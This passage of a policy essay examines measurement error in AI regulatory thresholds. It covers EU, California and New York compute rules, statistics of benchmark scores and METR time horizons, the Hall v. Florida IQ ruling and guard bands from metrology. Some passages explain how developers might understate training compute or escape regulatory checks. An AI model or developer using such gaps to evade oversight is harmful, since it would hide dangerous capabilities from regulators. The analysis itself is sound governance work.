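The Commission's 30 percent is a tolerance. Unlike the confidence interval of an IQ score, it has no stated share of cases in which the true value must fall inside it. Compute errors also don't average out over repeated attempts, because a developer that repeats the calculation with the same wrong utilisation gets the same wrong answer. A regulator therefore cannot turn an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ into a probability that the model exceeded the threshold, although a court could do roughly that with Smith's score of 72.

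A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. If it argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ should therefore have a somewhat easier case than the developer of one at 5 × 10²⁵, but it must comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides.

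### California and New York

The American laws are much less detailed. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical words. Neither definition gives a method of estimation or a margin of error, or mentions synthetic data, merged models or distillation.

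Both laws count "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. Under both, as in the EU, a plan to exceed the threshold can trigger duties before training is finished. But a company that finishes training with an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations cannot tell from either definition how accurate that estimate has to be, or whether to include the compute used to generate its synthetic data, so a court might have to decide.

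New York removed one source of uncertainty when it dropped its original definition of large developers, which was based on compute spending. The thresholds were more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Erben and colleagues consider training cost harder to measure than compute, partly because nobody has settled whether it should include salaries and experiments.

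### Checking a developer's figure

The Commission can now punish a false compute figure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Detecting a false figure is harder, and testing a model does not directly reveal its training compute.

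The simplest check in the Joint Research Centre study is to compare a developer's estimates of training compute based on hardware, architecture and perhaps electricity use. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a much stricter test would accuse honest developers. A company that lies consistently about its inputs could still pass.

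Cloud companies could provide independent evidence from their records of what they rent out and for how long. These records mainly give an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used for training. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies or own the data centre itself. The Commission would need other governments' help with the roughly 75 percent of data centres that are outside Europe.

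A regulator could also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That might expose a false report, but it would also flag developers who had found a more efficient way to train. To find undeclared training runs, the study suggests identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of big computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers. Logging on the chips could give much stronger assurance, but the study found that the technology was not yet available.

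By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify that a model is covered. The methods in the European study might catch a developer that hides an entire training run or understates its compute tenfold, but they would probably miss one that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure is 1.1 × 10²⁵. That report would be within the Commission's 30 percent margin anyway.

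## Estimating the error in a capability test

The European Commission chose its 30 percent tolerance for compute estimates, and nobody knows how often the true figure falls outside it. With a capability test, however, the tester can calculate a margin of error from the results, using methods psychologists developed long before anyone tested a language model.

### The standard error of an IQ score

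Test publishers calculate the standard error of measurement (SEM) from two numbers:

SEM = SD · √(1 − *r*)

SD is the standard deviation, about 15 points on an IQ test. *r* is the test's reliability, the share of the variance (SD squared) in people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores. With a reliability of 0.97:

SEM = 15 × √0.03 ≈ 2.6 points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 SEMs to either side of the observed score, or about 5 points.

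The formula splits the variance of observed scores into true-score variance and error variance. With a standard deviation of 15, observed scores have a variance of 225. If 97 percent of that comes from true scores, the other 3 percent (6.75) comes from error, and the square root of 6.75 gives an SEM of 2.6 points. The test on which Joseph Smith scored 72 had an SEM of 3 points, and working backward from that gives a reliability of 0.96.

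Nobody can observe a true score, so publishers estimate reliability by giving the test to a large sample of people. They may compare each person's results on two halves of the questions, or give the same people the test twice, some weeks apart. The two methods detect different errors. For example, a fever on the day of the test lowers a person's results on both halves, so comparing the halves mostly misses it, but a second sitting would reveal it.

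*Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* observed that *Hall* gave the standard error of measurement (SEM) constitutional status. But an SEM based on split halves of a test would leave out most of the effect of the test-taker's health and the examiner's manner, two of the causes of error the Court listed.

### The standard error of a model's success rate

Language models do not form a population with a standard deviation of 15, so testers work from the tasks instead. If a model attempts *n* independent tasks and succeeds on a share *p* of them, the standard error of its success rate is:

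SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model solves 46 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95 percent range runs from roughly 36 to 56 percent. Narrowing that range to 3 points either side would take about 1,060 tasks (1.96² × 0.46 × 0.54 / 0.03²), because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks.

This formula assumes that the 100 tasks are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The tester wants to know the model's average score over the whole pool, which is the closest thing the model has to a true score.

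The formula works badly for small tests, which are common when tasks need expert design. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such methods usually understate uncertainty dramatically when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case where a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of dangerous laboratory skills, *p* and the calculated standard error are both zero, which implies that the result is certain. Yet a model that could solve 14 percent of such tasks would still fail all 20 about one time in 20.

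Comparing two models also takes many tasks, which matters for the AI Act because its extra duties apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, even if both models answer the same questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing software for these calculations, reports a reanalysis of one public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

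### Related tasks and repeated runs

Tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several attacks on the same program. A model that understands the passage will probably answer most of its questions correctly, so each extra question adds little information. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for this grouping. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the ordinary calculation.

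A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 100 tasks formed 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance would triple, and the range around 46 percent would widen to 29–63 percent. The test would be about as informative as one with 33 independent tasks.

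Running the same tasks again removes only part of the error. It averages out random variation in the model's performance on each task, but not the error that comes from testing only a sample of possible tasks. Miller considers a case where difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model always fails to tasks it always solves. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

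Suppose a tester in that situation runs 100 tasks ten times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent tasks. The tester would calculate a margin of error of about 3 points either side, when the correct margin is about 6. Reruns take little effort, but they mainly show how the model does on those particular 100 tasks.

Real results fit this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way 83 percent of the time, while METR's type of statistical model would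 have predicted about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

Testers can also make a model's answers vary less by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against doing this just to make the score more stable. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature tripled the variance due to the choice of questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

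### Graders and test software

A grader's mistakes can bias a score as well as add noise to it. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5 percent of failed attempts and wrongly fails 10 percent of successful ones. A true success rate of 46 percent would be measured as about 44 percent, a small error, but a true rate of 2 percent would be measured as almost 7 percent. Tests of rare, dangerous abilities are therefore especially sensitive to false passes, and adding tasks does not remove this bias if the same grader marks them all.

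*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* identifies further sources of variation, including the hardware, randomness in the test environment and the use of AI models as judges. Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through the tasks. METR (2026) changed harnesses in January and tested five models on the same tasks with both. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old one, but the overall difference was small and nearly vanished when METR repeated the comparison on a newer set of tasks.

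The standard error from a single test does not include variation due to the choice of harness, because every task used the same one. A regulator could require developers to test with two harnesses and report both results. If a model did much better with one, the lower score might reflect poor elicitation.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes the best-known capability estimates that come with confidence intervals. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model would succeed half the time. METR collects tasks of different lengths, has each model attempt them several times, and fits a curve that relates success to length:

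*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one-half.

METR calculates the interval with a *bootstrap*. It randomly draws a new set of task families from the existing ones, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. This method accounts for both related tasks and repeated attempts at the same task.

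The first four estimates below come from METR's January update. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee.

| Model | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
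| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |

If a company set a capability threshold at ten hours, it could be reasonably confident that GPT-5 falls below it. The company couldn't tell which side of the threshold either Claude model falls on, because both models' intervals include ten hours.

Opus 4.6 has such a wide interval because the test was nearly too easy for it. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. This is a problem for safety thresholds because the models most likely to be near one are often the newest and strongest, which have the fewest suitable tasks.

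Adding harder tasks can reduce the uncertainty in a capability estimate. METR's earlier set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With the larger set, it was 2.3 times. METR added much longer tasks in a further update in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the new results, still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

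METR's intervals also leave some errors out. METR (2026) explored several of them in a March analysis of its statistical choices:

- **The shape of the curve.** When METR replaced the results of Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results produced a lower estimate because the fitted curve became steeper.
- **A handful of tasks.** Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the model was simply good at that kind of work.
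- **The human times.** METR treats these as exact, although a single person's time can easily be two or three times too long or too short. Correcting for this might reduce the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25 to 40 percent, but METR was very unsure of the figure.

Most of METR's alternative calculations gave estimates inside the published interval for Opus 4.6, partly because that interval was wide. Nguyen and Fithian tried a more flexible curve on 26 models, and some of their estimates for weaker models fell outside METR's original intervals.

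Errors in the human times may also make time horizons too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the intervals by only 14 percent, but a consistent error the size of the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's data are therefore much better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for judging whether one model has crossed a fixed threshold.

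### What developers report

Developers are less consistent than METR about publishing margins of error. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that the leading companies include error bars on only some of their charts, and the bars nearly always show one standard error. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95 percent interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. For the model that solved 46 of 100 tasks, the bar would run from 41 to 51 percent instead of 36 to 56. Smith's range of 69 to 75 was also narrow because it showed one standard error.

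Only 16 percent of 445 academic papers on AI benchmarks included any statistical test, according to the same article. Even a published confidence interval can mislead if the calculation treats related questions as independent. Miller thought Meta's intervals for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading tests for this reason.

Because the 2025 safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no figure for error, a company could compare a percentage without a margin of error with its threshold and still follow its policy. At a minimum, a system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) should give the number of tasks, the number of independent groups they form, the number of runs per task and a clustered 95 percent interval, all of which developers already have.

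Some estimates depend too much on judgment for a formula like this to work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so a threshold set at twice the earlier pace would fall inside it. Outsiders cannot recalculate the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The interval is more useful than a single number, but it partly reflects how unsure the assessors were.

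### Trials with people

Many capability thresholds concern how much a model helps a person carry out a task. The most direct test is an *uplift trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model and compare the results. These trials are expensive, especially when they involve laboratory work, so the groups may be small.

Consider a hypothetical trial with ten people in each group. Six succeed with the model and three without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

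√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.21

The 95 percent range runs from −12 to +72 points, so the model might lower people's chances of success, double them, or raise them by much more. The estimated ratio of success rates with and without the model is 2, with a range of about 0.7 to 5.9. The formulas for these ranges are only approximate with so few people.

| People in each group | 95 percent range for a 30-point difference |
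|---|---|
| 10 | −12 to +72 points |
| 40 | +9 to +51 points |
| 100 | +17 to +43 points |
| 690 | +25 to +35 points |

If the true difference is 30 points, a trial with ten people per group has about a 30 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. Researchers would therefore usually find "no significant uplift" from a model that doubles a novice's chances. A policy that treated this finding as evidence of safety would reward developers for running small trials. Developers should instead have to report the largest effect that the trial has not ruled out, which is 72 points in this example.

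Giving each person several tasks adds only a little information, because one person's results tend to be similar, like answers to questions about the same passage. Ten people who each attempt five tasks therefore provide much less information than 50 people who each attempt one.

### Precise tests of the wrong thing

These calculations concern reliability, or how much a result would change if the tester repeated the measurement. A reliable test may still lack *validity*, meaning that it may not measure the ability the threshold is about. Suppose a model correctly answers 46 percent of 10,000 independent multiple-choice questions about virology. The 95 percent range extends only one percentage point either side of that score. But the score is weak evidence of whether the model can help a novice grow a virus, because that also depends on noticing what has gone wrong and explaining how to fix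 it.

A test result can be written as a sum:

result = dangerous ability + validity gap + random error

The standard error describes only the last term. It comes from the variation among tasks of the kind in the test, and adding more of these tasks brings it towards zero. The validity gap stays the same size, because the results don't show how the model would do on kinds of tasks that the test left out.

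A model's measured capability can differ greatly between kinds of task. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work. That difference is much larger than its confidence intervals, which had usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation calls for judgment, whereas a computer can check most of the software tasks automatically.

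In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly, but the difference is far too large for METR's usual margin of error to explain.

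Better statistics cannot settle whether a time horizon is a valid measure. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for validity, the first of which is that the tasks represent the real work of interest. They assume the first three conditions hold and use their data to examine only the last two, which concern how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI.

To estimate a validity gap, someone has to compare the test with a more direct measure of the danger. A developer could test several models with both the virology quiz and an uplift trial, and check whether the models with higher quiz scores help people more. But if each trial had only ten people per group, random error could easily hide the relationship between quiz scores and uplift.

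## Deciding what happens when the range of error spans the line

Suppose a company has set a capability threshold at a 50 percent success rate. The model that solved 46 of 100 tasks has a 95 percent range of about 36 to 56 percent, so its true success rate could be on either side of the threshold. A better test would narrow the range, but some models would still score too close to the threshold to tell. The company therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for how to handle such scores. Florida had a rule of this kind for IQ scores, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down.

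### *Hall v. Florida*

In 1978 Freddie Lee Hall and an accomplice kidnapped and murdered Karol Hurst, a pregnant 21-year-old, and then killed a sheriff's deputy. Years before *Atkins*, a Florida judge found substantial evidence that Hall had been intellectually disabled all his life, but still sentenced him to death. After *Atkins*, Hall asked the state's courts to set the sentence aside and waited more than five years for a hearing.

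His IQ scores over four decades ranged from 60 to 80. The court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left scores from 71 to 80. Florida argued that his claim therefore failed, because a prisoner had to show a score of 70 or below before a court would hear other evidence of disability, such as school records or testimony from relatives. The Florida Supreme Court agreed. The statute itself referred only to performance two or more standard deviations below the average, and the ban on considering measurement error came from the state court's interpretation.

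In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Hall by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, found two connected faults in Florida's rule. The state treated an IQ score as conclusive evidence of intellectual capacity, when clinicians would also look at other evidence. It also relied on the score as a scientific measurement while refusing to recognise that it is imprecise. Kennedy noted that a score of 71 generally stands for a range of 66 to 76 with 95 percent confidence, or 68.5 to 73.5 with 68 percent confidence.

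The majority also relied on a count of states, which found that at most nine had a strict cutoff at an IQ of 70. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the count was misleading because it put states without a death penalty on Hall's side. Among the 31 states that still had the death penalty, he found ten that did not require courts to consider measurement error, twelve that considered it and nine with no clear position.

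The Court held that when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the prisoner must be able to present further evidence, including evidence of how he copes with daily life. It left open whether Hall was disabled, saying that he "may or may not be".

The Court kept the cutoff at about 70, but a score near it, such as 71, could no longer decide the case by itself. The Court accepted that Florida's statute could be constitutional if the state's courts allowed for measurement error. It left alone the states with a fixed cutoff of 75 or higher, which Hall had not challenged.

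### The missing confidence level

Alito argued that Florida already allowed for error by letting prisoners take several tests and submit all the scores. His more damaging complaint was about the majority's arithmetic. The standard error varies from test to test, and on Hall's most recent one it was 2.16 points. Yet the majority wrote as if a margin of five points suited every test. Alito could not tell which of three rules the Court had adopted, and they give different answers for the same prisoner:

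| Score on a test with an SEM of 2.16 | Hearing for any score up to 75 | Hearing if 70 is within one SEM | Hearing if 70 is within two SEMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 73 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 75 | Yes | No | No |

The commentary *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* describes the issue in the case as whether a 95 percent interval around 70 should replace the fixed score. But the majority opinion gives ranges at both 68 and 95 percent without specifying which to use.

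Alito also thought the ruling undermined the burden of proof. A state may require a prisoner to prove that he is more likely than not disabled. But if a prisoner's range only just reaches 70, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is roughly 17 percent when the range extends one SEM either side of his score, and 2.5 percent when it extends two.

This objection is weak if the range only entitles the prisoner to a hearing, because he must still prove his claim there. It is stronger if, as Alito read the majority, evidence of poor daily functioning could now make up for a failure to prove low intelligence.

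He was right that statistics cannot determine which confidence level the law should require. As he pointed out, anyone can calculate a 51 percent interval or a 99 percent one, and he would have left the choice to legislatures. AI regulators face the same choice, and a law that told developers to "take account of measurement error" without specifying a confidence level would repeat the majority's omission.

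### Four possible rules

A regulator could take the score as final, as Florida did. A model that solved 46 of 100 tasks would fall under the 50 percent line, and its developer would have no extra duties. This rule is cheap and predictable, but it gives the developer of a dangerous model a reason to prefer an imprecise test. A model with a true rate of 52 percent would score under the line about 42 percent of the time on a 25-task test, 31 percent on a 100-task test and 10 percent on a 1,000-task test.

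Moving the line is almost as simple. The regulator could lower it to 42 percent, much as some states set their IQ cutoff at 75. But the line would then stay there when testing improved. Alito objected to 75 for essentially this reason, since a margin chosen for tests with a standard error of three to five points was too wide for a test with a standard error of 2.16.

With a *guard band*, the line stays at 50 percent, but the duties begin at a lower score. The larger the test's error, the further that score is below the line, so the developer can narrow the band by testing more thoroughly.

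*Hall* itself required a second inquiry. A score inside the margin neither triggers the duties nor rules them out, so someone has to examine further evidence. This is the most accurate rule if the inquiry is good, but also the slowest. The regulator also has to decide what happens in the meantime, because a developer might release its model during the inquiry, whereas a prisoner stays in prison while the courts consider his claim.

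### How inspectors use guard bands

The guard band comes from metrology, the science of measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to decide whether something meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. Its examples include grocery scales and industrial waste water. The guide distinguishes the *tolerance limit*, the limit on the true value, from the *acceptance limit*, the measured value at which the inspector's decision changes. The guard band is the interval between them.

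When the two limits are the same, the guide calls the rule "simple acceptance". An item that measures almost exactly at the limit then has about a 50 percent chance of being on the wrong side. Inspectors often accept that risk, but usually only if the measurement is precise enough. One rule for checking instruments requires the uncertainty, at two standard errors, to be no more than a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have. An AI regulator could similarly treat scores as final only when the test's error is small enough.

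A guard band can be on either side of the tolerance limit. An inspector who mainly fears passing a bad item accepts only items that measure comfortably within the limit. One international standard uses a default band of two standard errors, which keeps the chance that an accepted item is bad to at most 2.3 percent. Traffic police worry instead about ticketing drivers who weren't speeding. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2 percent and the speed limit is 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding.

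Another of the guide's examples combines a guard band with a second inquiry. Nandrolone is a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals, so there is a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory whose measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20 treats a sample as suspect if it measures 2.37 or more, and suspect samples get a confirmation test. The band protects farmers from false suspicion, but a sample with a true value of 2.20 would be missed about four times in five. A regulator more worried about missed cases would put the band below the threshold and begin confirmation tests at about 1.63.

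For a capability threshold, it is usually right to err on the side of caution. A company that fears missing a dangerous model should clear a model only if its score is well below the line. The guide does not specify how much caution is right, because it treats where to set the limits as a business or policy decision.

### The price of a guard band

Suppose a regulator wants no more than a 5 percent chance of missing a model whose true success rate is exactly 50 percent. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error at that rate is 5 percentage points. On a bell curve, 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average, so the duties have to begin at:

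50 − (1.645 × 5) ≈ 41.8 percent

The drawback is that the regulator also flags models that are safely under the line. A model with a true rate of 40 percent would score above 41.8 percent about 36 percent of the time.

With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the guard band starts at 45.9 percent. The chance that the model with a true score of 40 percent scores high enough to reach the guard band drops below 1 percent, while the regulator's protection against missed triggers stays the same. The table counts whole tasks, which changes some figures by a point or two.

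| True success rate | 100 tasks, duties from 50 correct | 100 tasks, duties from 42 correct | 400 tasks, duties from 184 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 3 percent triggered | 38 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 45 percent | 18 percent | 76 percent | 36 percent |
| 50 percent | 54 percent | 96 percent | 95 percent |
| 52 percent | 69 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent |

Adding tasks does not eliminate false triggers. Even with 400 tasks, a model with a true score of 45 percent would face the duties about a third of the time. The band also has to be wider when the tasks are related. If 100 related tasks provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, the duties would have to start at about 36 percent.

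A second test would reduce false triggers further. If every model that solved at least 42 of 100 tasks took a fresh test of 400 tasks, with duties applying from 184 correct, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent would reach both cutoffs only about 0.3 percent of the time. But a model at 50 percent could fall short at either stage, so the share of such models that avoid the duties would rise to about 9 percent. A regulator who wants to keep that share at 5 percent would have to lower the cutoff at each stage.

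### Choosing the width

The 5 percent in this example was arbitrary. A regulator can replace it with the earlier comparison between *F*, the cost of a false trigger, and *M*, the cost of a missed one. If *q* is the probability that the model is truly over the line, imposing the duties has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) · *F*, and not imposing them has an expected cost of *q* · *M*. The first is smaller, and the duties are worth imposing, when:

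*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

To turn this into a guard band, the regulator must estimate *q* from the test score. If all true rates seemed about equally likely before the test, *q* is the share of a bell curve, centred on the score, that lies above the line. For the model that solved 46 of 100 tasks, *q* is about 21 percent. The duties are then justified if a missed trigger does at least about four times as much harm as a false one.

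| Cost of a missed trigger relative to a false one | Act when *q* exceeds | Duties start, 100 tasks | Duties start, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75 percent | 53.4 percent | 51.7 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 4 times | 20 percent | 45.8 percent | 47.9 percent |
| 19 times | 5 percent | 41.8 percent | 45.9 percent |
| 99 times | 1 percent | 38.4 percent | 44.2 percent |

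A regulator who picks a 5 percent error rate out of habit is therefore treating a missed trigger as 19 times as bad as a false one, perhaps without noticing. Under Alito's standard of "more likely than not", the two errors count as equally bad. Equal weighting is hard to defend for a threshold on help with biological weapons, but it may be reasonable for a compute threshold.

The assumption that all true rates were equally likely matters too. OIML's guide uses Bayes' theorem to combine the measurement with what the inspector already knew. Suppose a model scores 45 percent on 100 tasks. With no other information, the chance that its true rate exceeds 50 percent is about 16 percent. If earlier evidence points to a rate of about 35 percent, give or take 5 points, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. If the trend in recent models points to 55 percent with the same uncertainty, the chance rises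 to 50 percent.

New frontier models tend to improve on their predecessors, so this kind of evidence will often favour caution. But developers usually have the most information about their own models and something to gain from a low estimate. A regulator should make them commit to that estimate before they run the test.

### "Cannot rule out" decisions

AI companies have had to act on uncertain results without anything this explicit. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it decided that it could no longer rule out the need for them. Opus 4 had done clearly better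 than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

That was enough under the company's policy. Anthropic explained in its announcement that a model needs the stronger safeguards if it reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is "sufficiently far below". Uncertainty therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas a prisoner in an IQ case must still prove his claim. Anthropic continued testing and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. In effect, it combined a guard band with a second inquiry and kept the safeguards in place during the inquiry. But Anthropic did not put a number on "sufficiently far", so outsiders could not check where the band began.

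OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. According to the ChatGPT agent system card, the company treated the agent as having High biological capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind puts alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is closer to *Hall*, because a score near the line led to further investigation before the full consequences applied.

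Precaution is less burdensome when crossing a threshold does not by itself stop a release. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry group, describes two thresholds that companies typically use in sequence. The first identifies a model that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. The second determines whether the company can release or further train the model once the safeguards are in place. A false trigger at the first threshold leads the company to add unnecessary safeguards, while one at the second could block the model's release or further training.

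### Buffers measured in compute

Anthropic once had a numerical margin. Its original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods) between its current models and a capability threshold. Such a buffer can allow for capability gains from further training after a test, which the test's standard error does not include.

To apply the buffer, however, a company must know how quickly test scores rise with compute. A sixfold increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling added 5 points to a model's success rate, a company with a line at 50 percent would need to act at about 37 percent. If each doubling added 10 points, the company would need to act at about 24 percent.

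In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company then replaced the number with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities. Keeping a made-up number would have given false precision, but dropping it removed the only part of the margin that an outsider could have checked.

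### What current policies do

By February 2026, Anthropic had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

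The same thing happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model was below the threshold but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks, one of the duties triggered by crossing the threshold, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The cost rule supports this choice. Writing a report is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so there was little to gain from arguing about which side of the line the model was on.

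That reasoning is harder to accept when the consequence is severe. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic was able to implement the safeguards of May 2025, but it later warned that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for higher levels alone. At those levels, being unable to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced the company to pause. Anthropic cited this problem, the ambiguity of its tests and a political climate hostile to regulation as its reasons for restructuring the policy.

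Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 2026, still lists capability thresholds. At each one, it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not commit to following all of these recommendations on its own. Some of the thresholds have a margin built into their wording, though the policy sets no numerical guard band. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if, for example, it should "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress and it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause.

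"Expect" and "plausible" set different standards of proof. "Expect" suggests that the doubling is more likely than not, while "plausible" could describe a much smaller probability. The range of METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic included the threshold, so the result depended heavily on how the company read "expect".

### When margins pile up

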